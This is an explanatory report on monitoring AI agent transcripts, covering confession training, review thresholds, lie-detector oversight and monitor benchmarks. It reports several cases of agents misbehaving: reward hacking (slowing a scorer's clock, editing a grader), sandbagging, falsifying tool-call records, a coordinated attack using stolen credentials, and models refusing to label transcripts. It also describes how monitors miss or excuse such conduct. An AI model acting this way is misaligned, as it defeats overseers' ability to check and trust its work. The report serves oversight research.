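Transluce hopes to take about 100,000 programs from published research and run each on about 10,000 inputs, producing about a trillion tokens in total. It would start by training small models on single tasks, then test whether training on about 100 tasks improves performance on each one. Next, it would test whether a larger model can handle tasks it wasn't specifically trained on. It would then use reinforcement learning for behaviours so rare that a model seldom finds an example by guessing. Each stage has a stated test of success. In a last round of training, the model would learn to turn a plain-language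 question into a program and explain why the program fits the question.

Each result in the training data comes from running a program, so Steinhardt argues that the data can't be wrong. The results are accurate, but a program can still be a poor test of the question. In the sandbagging example, a weak judge could report a drop in skill where there was none, and the model would learn to predict the judge's mistakes. According to the plan, unnatural inputs could also lead to poor answers. Transluce promised regular updates but appears to have published no results from the plan by early December 2026.

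The plan also concerns how a model tends to behave, while a reviewer usually wants to know what an agent did in a particular run. It could still help train summarizers, because programs that set up a situation and log the outcome could produce many labelled transcripts.

### Training an agent to confess

Developers can also train the agent to disclose what it did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a report, called a confession, that a model writes after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the stated or implied instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes anything uncertain or ambiguous.

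The reward for the main answer covers correctness, helpfulness, style and other qualities. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and its score never affects the reward for the answer. An agent that cheats on a test and admits it can therefore keep any reward it got by cheating and also get the full reward for honesty. If developers later used confessions to penalize the cheating, the agent would have a reason to hide it again.

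OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, that is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. If it had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to admit 22% of its violations.

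In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge that was bad at counting words. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its actual length, and the judge accepted these labels. The same judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, until they reported nearly every violation.

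Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this by arguing that the truth is usually easier to defend than a lie. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating then earns a higher expected reward. If the model later denies cheating, the denial might also fool the judge half the time. But the model can easily support an admission by pointing to the line where it cheated, so admitting it earns a higher expected reward as long as the judge accepts a true admission more than half the time.

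Grading a confession doesn't require knowing whether the model broke a rule. Developers can therefore train confessions on every kind of task, not just those with planted events, so the model can't learn to be honest only in situations that look like tests. But a judge with no information about the credential file may give full marks to a confession that leaves it out. Planted or logged events would be a good way to check for this error.

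The follow-up also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say plainly that it had failed to follow an instruction, where before it might only have expressed doubt. Its confessions changed little when it had behaved well. Results seemed to get worse on a sandbagging test in which the model had been told that a high score would prevent its release. In most of these cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to avoid a high score, so a reviewer would miss the motive, which might matter more than the wrong answers themselves.

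Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to a monitor, either alongside the model's visible reasoning or in place of it. In many tests the monitor did worse with confessions than with the reasoning, though in some they helped. Many of those tests measured whether a hint had influenced the answer, which a model wouldn't normally confess to. Confessions also work when there is no visible reasoning, as in most of the SWE-chat sessions.

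Training one model both to do a task and to report honestly on it could let each kind of training affect the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays switched off while the model writes its main answer, so the training can't change how the model does its work. The paper also describes Self-Report Fine-Tuning, an earlier method that trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. Those models also became more willing to admit to hidden objectives in adversarial tests, which suggests that honesty about small matters can carry over to larger ones.

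### Mistakes the agent doesn't know about

OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realized it had made a mistake. Barak and colleagues expect deliberate cheating to be easier to confess, since the model has evidence of the cheating.

The payments run contains events of both kinds. The user's written instructions asked for the integration test, so an agent that confesses by going through the instructions one by one should report that it never ran the test. The agent skipped a failing test on purpose and could easily say so. It would mention opening the credential file only if it recognized an unstated rule against opening files outside the project. If it thought it was tidying up its own work when it overwrote the shared history, it could sincerely report that it had followed every instruction.

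A fixed format also limits confessions because a model may answer honestly about everything on the list and leave out a problem that no item covers, which visible reasoning might have revealed. Barak and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether a model confesses more accurately about its own work than about another model's. It may, because it can draw on the internal activity behind its answer as well as the text while it writes the confession. But after a run of several days, the agent may be working from a condensed history of its actions, which may no longer include the credential file.

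## Choosing what to flag when reviewing time is limited

A monitor can score every transcript that a company's agents produce, but someone has to decide what score is high enough to send a transcript to a human reviewer. A low threshold catches more problems but overwhelms reviewers with false alarms.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 transcripts in a month, 100 of which contain a serious problem, and a person needs ten minutes to check each flag. Here is how one monitor might do at two thresholds:

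| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 0.1% |
| Real problems flagged | 80 | 50 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 100 |
| All flags | 5,075 | 150 |
| Precision | 1.6% | 33% |
| Reviewing time | 846 hours | 25 hours |

There are 999 harmless transcripts for every bad one, so even a 5% false-positive rate produces many false alarms. At the loose threshold, reviewers would read about 62 false alarms for each real problem, and the work would take nearly five people full-time. At the strict threshold, one person could finish in a week but would see only half the problems.

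Base rates can be much higher in code review. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that about 5% of the code changes deployed at Prime Video led to a recorded incident. If problems were that common among the transcripts, precision at the loose threshold would be 46% instead of 1.6%. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six AI reviewers on short functions. With one prompt, about 35% of their rejections would be of correct code if 10% of the functions had defects, and 12% if 30% did. If one function in 1,000 had defects, about 98% of the rejections would be wrong at the same error rates.

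### Setting the threshold

The loose threshold finds 30 more problems than the strict one but takes 821 more hours, or about 27 hours for each extra problem. The extra time is worthwhile if the average missed problem would take up more than 27 hours of the company's staff time, as many serious problems would.

For a single transcript, a review is worthwhile when:

chance of a problem × cost of missing it > cost of the review

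This assumes the reviewer would recognize the problem and could still prevent the loss. If that were true only half the time, the left side would be half as large.

In the payments run, acting on the credential file saved 20 hours. A ten-minute check for a problem of that size saves time on average if the problem's probability is above about 0.8%. For a problem that would waste two hours, the probability has to be above about 8%. A monitor should therefore have a lower threshold for flagging credential reads than for flagging untidy code.

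When problems waste enough time, the rule calls for more reviewing than anyone can do. If each of the 100 problems wasted 1,000 hours, reading all 100,000 transcripts would be worthwhile, but it would take almost 17,000 hours. A team with 200 hours can check 1,200. It does best to multiply each transcript's chance of a problem by the hours the problem would likely waste, start with the highest result and stop when time runs out. The available hours then set the threshold. If reviewing the transcripts just below it would still save many times the hours it takes, the team has a good argument for hiring more reviewers.

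A second model can recheck the flags so that reviewers spend less time on false alarms. Suppose it kept 90% of the real problems flagged at the loose threshold and discarded 95% of the false alarms. Reviewers would get 72 real problems among 322 flags and could check them all in 54 hours. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested such filters on warnings from automatic code checkers at a company, and the best one sorted 93% to 94% of them correctly. But high overall accuracy doesn't rule out losing rare problems, such as those that the second stage of Anthropic's monitoring apparently discarded.

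### Random checks of unflagged transcripts

A team that reads only flagged transcripts won't learn what its monitor missed. At the loose threshold, 94,925 transcripts go unflagged, and 20 of them contain a serious problem. The team doesn't know about those 20, but it can read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts to look for missed problems.

Suppose it reads 300, which takes 50 hours, and finds no problems. If a share r of the unflagged transcripts contained one, the chance of this result would be:

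(1 − r)^300

This chance is 5% when r is about 1%. At 95% confidence, then, the clean sample is compatible with a rate of up to about 1%, or some 950 missed problems. That is more than nine times as many as the whole collection contains. (A quick way to get the limit for any clean sample is to divide 3 by the number of transcripts read.)

The limit is also too low if reviewers miss problems in the transcripts they read. If they catch only half of the problems, the limit doubles to about 2%.

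The team would need a much larger sample to show that the monitor misses very little. To rule out 20 or more missed problems, they would have to read about 13,200 transcripts. This would take 2,200 hours, well over twice the time needed to check every flag.

Small random samples can still detect large failures. If the monitor missed a kind of problem that appeared in 2% of the unflagged transcripts, a random sample of 300 of them would almost certainly include an example, even if nobody had thought to look for it. Measuring recall with planted events takes less work, but it only covers the kinds of event that someone plants.

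The team can improve its chances by sampling more where problems are likely, such as just below the threshold or in runs with access to passwords. Suppose 15 of the 20 missed problems are among the 5,000 unflagged transcripts with the highest scores. A random sample of 300 from those 5,000 would have about a 60% chance of including at least one problem, compared with 6% for 300 drawn from all the unflagged transcripts. The team should still check some of the others and must allow for the uneven sampling when it estimates the overall rate.

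### How Google and Meta chose thresholds

Code review has faced the same shortage of attention for much longer. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's AutoCommenter, a model that comments on code that breaks the company's guidelines. To protect developers' trust, the team at first showed only comments with a confidence score above 0.98. They then examined several hundred results by hand and found that about 80% of the comments below the threshold were also correct. The model scored comments about some guidelines higher than others, whether or not the comments were correct, so the team set a separate threshold for each guideline. A transcript monitor could have the same fault, for example if it scored disabled tests higher than credential reads because its training data contained more disabled tests.

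Correct comments could still be unwelcome. Developers found only 54% of the comments they rated to be useful. Fifteen other developers then assessed about 370 of these comments and found that the poor ones clustered around certain guidelines. Some guidelines were too vague to act on, and some comments were trivial, such as one about a missing full stop. Removing 17 guidelines would have raised the useful share to 66%. The team removed five more and rewrote the explanations for the most common ones, which together brought the share to the team's target of 80%.

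Removing whole categories of flags is riskier with transcripts. Most flags about credential files may be false alarms, but the few real ones could be among the most damaging problems a company has. Raising the threshold for that category, or adding a second check, would be safer than removing the category.

Meta gives each code change a risk score. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, used past changes to train models that predict which new ones will cause a severe fault. Meta holds back a fixed share of the riskiest changes, and the share depends on how many engineers are available and how much harm a fault would do. The researchers tested the models on historical data:

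| Riskiest changes held back | Typical use | Faults caught by the model then in use | Faults caught by the best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Weekends | 18.7% | About 26% |
| 10% | Medium impact on users | 27.9% | About 42% |
| 50% | Busy periods such as Black Friday | 84.6% | About 89% |

Holding back 5% of changes at random would catch about 5% of the faults, so the scores help a lot. But even using the scores to hold back half of all changes would let through more than a tenth of the severe faults.

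Meta now also uses the scores to decide which changes need no human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called RADAR. For most AI-written changes, RADAR applies fixed rules, checks the risk score, and has a language model read the code. A change that fails any step goes to a person. When Meta relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, RADAR's approval rate reached 60%.

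The more than 535,000 changes that RADAR reviewed had production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. Much of that difference is probably due to selection, because RADAR handles changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. The result suggests that people can skip reviewing many low-risk changes without obvious harm, but not that RADAR reviews code better than they do.

If people don't deliberately choose what to skip, they may end up skipping work at random. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects and found that people reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use. For contributors it classed as "fleet operators", the rate was below 30%.

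### How many flags developers act on

Field studies of AI review comments get very different results, partly because they count different things. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments by three AI tools and counted a comment as resolved if someone marked its discussion as resolved. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, counting a suggestion as adopted only if the code moved closer to it and the change survived into the final version. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports how often code authors at OpenAI changed their code in response to the company's review tool.

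| Study | What counted as acting on a comment | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marked the discussion as resolved | 54.8% to 72.9%, depending on the tool |
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changed the code in response | 52.7% |
| Vijayvergiya and colleagues | The author fixed the fault before merging | About 40% |
| Zhong and colleagues | The final code reflected the suggestion | 16.6% |

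By the strictest measure, developers adopted 56.5% of human reviewers' suggestions, so the definition of adoption alone doesn't explain the low figure for AI.

Developers have many reasons for not adopting a suggestion besides its being wrong. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that developers had answered but not adopted. In 28.7% of cases the suggestion was incorrect, and in 16.4% it was unnecessary. In 24.0% the developer fixed the problem another way, so flagging it was still useful. In another 11.2% the developer claimed to have fixed the problem, but the researchers found no matching change. A resolved discussion therefore doesn't prove that anyone fixed the code.

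Cynthia and colleagues found replies to only 1,056 of 15,652 unresolved comments, so most had no reply to explain why they were ignored. Those comments may have been wrong, or nobody may have read them. A team that wants to know how well its transcript monitor works should therefore ask reviewers to record a verdict on every flag, including the ones they dismiss.

### What false alarms do to attention

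Even accurate flags can distract reviewers if the flags concern minor problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers worked with AI-written reviews. The developers found additional minor faults but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. On the payments run, a list of minor coding faults could likewise keep a reviewer from noticing the credential file.

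After many false alarms, people also tend to respond less to real ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *ConceptRM* (2026) warns that junior developers may accept wrong comments that sound authoritative, while senior developers spend their time disproving them.

Direct evidence that reviewers of AI-written code grow careless is weaker. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents. Their average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of their reviews to 36.6% in the second. The reviewers may have become complacent, but the agents may also have improved over the seven months of the study. The reviewers' comments showed no clear decline in technical detail.

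### OpenAI's case for precision

Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall when they built OpenAI's code review tool. They argue that safeguards often fail because people find them too slow or noisy and stop using them. They want to show developers findings with a high value of:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The last term covers the harm a false alarm does beyond the time spent checking it, such as lost trust. Suppose a correct flag saves 10 hours and takes 10 minutes to check. If false alarms do no other harm, the flag is worth showing when its chance of being correct is above 1.7%. If each false alarm also harms the reviewer's attention and trust as much as losing half an hour would, the flag's chance of being correct has to be above 6.3%.

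A flag is useful only if someone reads it properly. In the example of 100,000 transcripts, the loose threshold flags 80 real problems and the strict one flags 50. If reviewers at the strict threshold recognize all 50, those at the loose threshold must recognize more than 50 of their 80 to do better. They might not, because they have to read 62 false alarms for each real problem.

This argument is strongest for a tool that developers can switch off, and weaker for one whose flags a safety team has to read, especially if a missed problem could be disastrous. The formula accounts for this, since a very large saving makes a flag worth showing even when it is unlikely to be correct. Trębacz and colleagues favour recall for the automatic checks used in training, where false alarms don't take up a developer's time.

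Users also notice low recall. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that the most frequent problem with AI review was incomplete comments, which 54% encountered at least half the time. A tool that flags little may also give false reassurance. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

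Better information can improve precision and recall at once. When OpenAI let its model search the whole codebase and run code, the model caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms. More than half of the developers in the survey gave their review tools instructions specific to a project or team. A transcript monitor would also benefit from seeing the user's instructions and the company's rules on which files an agent may open.

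### Where the comparison with code review fails

Tests can still catch a fault in code that a reviewer missed, and RADAR also holds approved AI-written changes for a time so that a person can reject them. If a bad change gets through, engineers can often reverse it. These safeguards don't help with the credential file in the payments run, because reading it changed no code and reversing the agent's changes wouldn't make the password secret again.

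A code author can also correct a mistaken flag. For example, one developer told an AI tool that the check it flagged as missing was already there, "4 lines above". A transcript reviewer, however, usually didn't do the work and may know little about it. They can question the agent, but agents' accounts of their own work are often false or incomplete.

Most faults in code are accidents, whereas an agent might try to make misconduct look routine. A threshold based on past accidents could miss the cases that matter most, so random checks are more important for transcripts than for code. Meta could also train its models on records of past incidents, but few companies have enough confirmed cases of agent misconduct to do the same, so their estimates of the chance of a problem will be rough.

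### Rules for sending a case to a person

Written rules can send a case to a person for reasons that a single score doesn't capture. Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, use such rules in a benchmark that tests whether agents act safely over long interactions. Code first checks each run against the applicable policy, and AI judges handle questions that need interpretation. A run goes to a human reviewer if at least one of these conditions holds:

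- The AI judges reach materially different conclusions.
- A judge's confidence is below a set threshold.
- The checks establish what happened, but not whether the agent was right to act or refuse.
- Something went wrong while the run was under way, and its effect on the outcome is unclear.
- The evidence supports more than one plausible interpretation.

The reviewer receives a short evidence packet. It contains the user's goal, the relevant policy, the disputed part of the run with its tool calls and results, and the state of the system before and after. It also includes the automated verdicts and the reasons they differ. The reviewer fills in a form with a decision, the evidence for it, and their confidence.

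A packet like this would work well for the overwritten history in the payments run. The reviewer could see the command, the history before and after it, and the company's rule, and might need only a few minutes. For the missing integration test, the packet would need the user's full instructions and the result of a search for the test. Showing the automated verdicts is risky, since people relied too much on an AI checker's verdict in the experiment by Jain and colleagues. A company could hide the verdicts until the reviewer has recorded a first opinion.

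All five conditions concern doubt about the right answer. If the judges confidently agree that opening the credential file was routine, no person will see the case. A company therefore also needs rules based on severity, such as sending a person every case where an agent reads a credential file outside the project, whatever the judges conclude.

Severity rules have to be narrow, or they will use up all the reviewing time. For example, if irreversible commands were as common as in SWE-chat, a rule that escalated every one would flag most runs of 600 actions. A rule limited to commands that affect shared files or other people's work would flag far fewer.

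Some systems send risky actions to another model instead of a person. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), OpenAI describes a separate agent that approves or denies actions outside a coding agent's sandbox, the restricted area where it normally works. This spares the user many interruptions, but the company has to check a sample of the reviewing agent's decisions too.

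### Sending suspicious answers to better labellers

Developers can also ration expert attention during training. SOLiD, short for Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors, sends only suspicious answers to experts, so that labellers are less likely to reward convincing lies. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested it on models of many sizes. It works in four steps:

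1. Developers train a lie detector on a small set of answers labelled truthful or deceptive. In these tests it was a probe that read the model's internal activity.
2. The detector scores the answers that need labels for training.
3. Answers above a threshold go to a costly, trusted labeller, and the rest go to a cheap one that makes more mistakes.
4. Training then continues as in ordinary RLHF.

The researchers set the detector to catch 99% of the deceptive answers in the training data. After training, the rate of undetected deception was 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. Larger models probably do better because their internal activity differs more clearly between truthful and deceptive answers. Even 14% is far higher than 99% recall would suggest. One likely reason is that training can reward the kinds of lies the detector misses, so it catches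 a smaller share of the new deceptive answers than of the old ones.

The earlier paper that introduced SOLiD, *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), found that three things made honesty more likely than evasion: a more accurate detector, less exploration of new answers during training, and a stronger penalty for moving away from an honest starting model.

SOLiD saves money only if the detector rarely flags honest answers. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the detector on the same kind of data as the main model, it caught 90% of a Qwen model's deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1.9% of its honest ones. Detectors trained on other datasets wrongly flagged between 43% and 67%, which would give trusted labellers more than 20 times as many honest answers to review. The increase was smaller for a Llama model, from 0.3% to between 3.7% and 14%.

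Other lie detectors have had similar trouble with unfamiliar cases. Models that Anthropic trained to detect lies had an AUC of 0.95 on familiar kinds of lies, but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. UK AISI found that detectors based on internal activity or word probabilities did much worse on models trained to have hidden beliefs than on models told to lie.

SOLiD-Defer, a variant of SOLiD, gives every flagged answer a negative reward without asking an expert. It did almost as well as the full method when false alarms were rare, but it would punish many honest answers if false alarms were common.

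Hollinsworth and colleagues used conversations in which the text revealed the lie, so a model reading the text could have outperformed the probe. Their results are therefore better evidence about how changes in data affect an escalation system than about the best way to detect lies. A company that moves its transcript monitor to a new kind of agent should expect the false-positive rate to change, and should measure it on a labelled sample before deciding how many reviewers it needs.

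## How AI readers have performed on real agent transcripts

To measure how well a monitor works, a company needs transcripts that people have already checked. METR's *MALT* (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts, 2025) is a collection of them, released with test results for the monitors of the time.

### The first results on METR's transcripts

People reviewed 2,690 of the collection's 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. METR was mainly interested in reward hacking (cheating on a task's scoring) and sandbagging. In one case of reward hacking, an agent that had to speed up a training program skipped the training and handed in a ready-made model.

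Natural examples were scarce. METR staff found 103 runs with reward hacking by investigating unusual scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and having models sort transcripts. They found no clear case of natural sandbagging, although 32 agents gave up with plenty of their budget left. So they instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks or hold back in other ways, then had another model remove any mention of these instructions from Claude's reasoning.

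The monitors were simple. Software split each transcript into pieces and repeated the first five messages in every piece, so that the model knew what the task was. The model then gave a score from 0 to 10 and a reason for it. The best monitors did as follows on the transcripts that people had reviewed:

| | Reward hacking | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Recall at a 5% false-positive rate | 87% | 78% |

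METR chose 5% because its researchers could check about that many false alarms during an evaluation. The results hardly changed when a model rewrote the agents' reasoning to be shorter, vaguer or partly in other languages.

These figures probably overstate the monitors' performance. METR compared each kind of misbehaviour only with entirely harmless runs, so a monitor didn't have to tell reward hacking from other faults. The natural examples are those METR's searches found. A cheat with an ordinary score and no telltale words might not be in the collection, and a monitor might well miss it too. With only about 100 examples of reward hacking, a recall of 87% also has a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points either way.

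The sandbagging results are weaker evidence still, because the agents told to sandbag often wrote down their intentions. After editing, one reasoned, "I want to sabotage this task". When METR hid the reasoning from the monitors, the monitors caught less sandbagging but about as much reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the code. METR warns that real sandbagging could look just like the work of a weaker model, so that no one could detect it from a single transcript.

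Some of the missed cases were plain misconduct. In one run, an agent slowed the clock that the scoring program used to time its work, and wrote a comment beside the code about shrinking "the notion of time seen by the scorer". The monitor, o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. A reviewer who checked that explanation against the code would have found the error, but reviewers have little reason to check a score of 0.

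Most monitors also gave scores at or near the ends of the scale. If a monitor gives hundreds of transcripts a 10, a safety team with 200 hours to review them can't tell from the scores which to read first.

### Newer models on the same transcripts

A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reran the test with two of METR's original models (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

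Recall for reward hacking therefore seems to have risen from 87% to almost 100%, while recall for sandbagging barely moved from 78%. The sandbagging that was missed may have left too little evidence in the transcripts for even a better reader to find. The comparison is rough, though. METR released only the 7,179 transcripts from tasks that were already public, so the rerun may have used a smaller set. The transcripts had also been online for a year, so the newer models may have trained on some of them.

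All the models caught a run in which OpenAI's o3 edited the function that graded its work so that every submission would pass. This case was easy because o3 had explained in its reasoning what the edit would do. The models missed some less obvious cases, and Hall and Thompson found that trying to catch more of the real problems left them with more false alarms to sift through.

Hall and Thompson also wanted to test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both models refused to label the transcripts. They suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept close to METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. A monitor upgraded to one of these models could stop working, so safety teams should count refusals separately from low scores.

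Besides MALT, Hall and Thompson used a dataset of risky actions that agents took while working for real users. Such data is a better guide to everyday work than MALT, which consists of test tasks and, for sandbagging, mostly staged behaviour.

### Estimating how common a problem is

Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case of misbehaviour, but are "extremely useful" for estimating how common it is. An estimate can tolerate many wrong verdicts as long as someone has measured how often the monitor errs in each direction:

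estimated rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

Suppose a monitor with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% flags 750 of 10,000 transcripts. The estimated share of transcripts with problems is (0.075 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 3.3%, which is about 333 transcripts. An evaluator can report that figure without knowing which 267 flags are correct or which 67 problem transcripts the monitor missed.

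The estimate is accurate only if the two error rates are. If the false-positive rate were 6% instead of 5%, the same 750 flags would imply that 2.0% of transcripts had a problem, and if it were 4%, they would imply 4.6%. The method fails for rare problems because nobody knows a monitor's false-positive rate precisely enough. If one transcript in 1,000 had a problem, the monitor would flag 5.075% of transcripts, compared with 5% if none did.

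Transluce estimated that severe cases of overselling success and of evading monitoring each occurred in around 2% of real coding sessions. At that frequency, most flags from a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate would be false, so measuring how often these behaviours occur requires a monitor with far fewer false positives or people to check the flags. MALT can't be used to estimate their frequency because METR went looking for misbehaviour, so the collection contains far more of it than ordinary use would.

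### Reading 1,300 transcripts in six days

In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let outsiders examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and discusses at unusual length how much they trust those findings.

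Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the transcripts to 10,000 typical novels. At 100,000 words per novel, one person would need about 33 working years to read that much.

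The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. The core of the work was a series of twelve sweeps, each of which looked for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people:

1. The model went through every transcript, one context window at a time, and listed the entries that showed the behaviour. It explained each entry and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
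2. An analysis agent read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the others, went back to the transcripts where necessary, and wrote up its conclusions.
3. The investigators read the write-ups and tried to check them against the transcripts.

The third step was the bottleneck. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and often did not highlight the most important findings. The investigators did not have time to use much of the final analysis from three of the twelve sweeps.

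They also caught the agents making mistakes, sometimes only after a while. One agent left a lot of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent told to search for anything interesting made many claims that did not hold up when checked, although it did find some good examples of conflict between agents.

The wording of a question could greatly change the answer. One sweep found that at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and also counted some tampering with the scoring.

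An early sweep for deception missed some of the tampering, but a later one designed to find it turned up at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had falsified part of the record of their tool calls. Even the later sweep missed some cases that the investigators knew about. All the falsified entries they found were small, obvious tests. Still, reviewers can normally trust tool calls more than any other part of a transcript, and if that record is falsified, even a summary that matches it will be wrong about what the agent did.

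METR believes that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors and written more useful reports. It also says that a similar investigation in the time available would have been "completely infeasible" without AI.

*How good are slop-vestigators*, published in September 2026, tried to measure how much AI investigators find. The title comes from Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who jokingly called METR's inquiry a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. The benchmark gives a model the logs of a website that agents had used as a message board and asks it to work out what happened. A grader then compares the model's report with 38 findings from a human investigation. The logs are site records rather than agent transcripts, but picking out what matters is much the same task in both.

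Claude Opus 5 scored highest of twelve models, with 51.5% on a measure that weights coverage of the findings at 70% and the opening summary at 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol came next with 48.6% when it had two hours, up from 29% when it had ten minutes. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, scored 38.4%, partly because it was worse at choosing what to include. When the researchers allowed longer reports, its coverage of the findings rose by six percentage points, twice the next-largest gain, so it had evidently found some facts that it left out of the short version.

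### Readers that took the agent's side

METR reports that its analysis agents often uncritically accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private code repository, with an innocuous-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote this up didn't clearly say that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

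The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case. It replied that the first might have overstated the concern, because the agent under review had approval from "the board" and might also have had approval from the repository's owner. The board was the message board where the agents were planning the attack. Albergotti compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers approved of the job.

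The first analysis was already too mild, so the second made matters worse. METR saw no outright lie in either analysis and had no specific evidence that either agent had played down the deception on purpose, but a reviewer who read only the analyses would still have been misled.

METR warns that its analysis agents probably made errors that nobody caught. The agents' biases probably also affected the investigators' own impressions, by making the reasoning in the transcripts seem more innocent than it was or the teamwork more impressive. The investigators had no protection against analysis agents that tried to deceive them. They noticed no lies, but they aren't confident that they would have.

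Anthropic had a similar problem with a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning after a run. It tested the monitor on incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. The monitor caught the other incidents, but Anthropic found that it would have missed this one because the model's reasoning persuaded it too.

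People seem to make the same mistake. In July 2026, in its first public account of the incidents, Anthropic wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The company later concluded that the reasoning was biased, and that it had been wrong to describe Claude's beliefs so confidently when its only evidence was Claude's own account.

Anthropic researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from an earlier run one at a time, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to take the results as signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the run. A possible remedy is for an AI reader to judge the agent's actions and their results before seeing its reasoning. The reader should still see the reasoning eventually, because METR's monitors needed it to catch sandbagging. If the reader then changes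 its verdict from bad to good, a person should probably review the case.

### Transcripts that nobody selected

The worst error in Anthropic's inquiry was a failure to find all the relevant transcripts. For its July account, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. Because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to report quickly, it relied on an agentic search, in which a model decides where to look. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August, while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. Checking summaries could not have revealed the gap, because the missing transcripts were never summarized.

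Anthropic then searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, fewer than one in 50, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude read those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as severe.

That is reassuring, but four known incidents are a small test. A scan that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the scan. An incident of a different kind might be harder to find.

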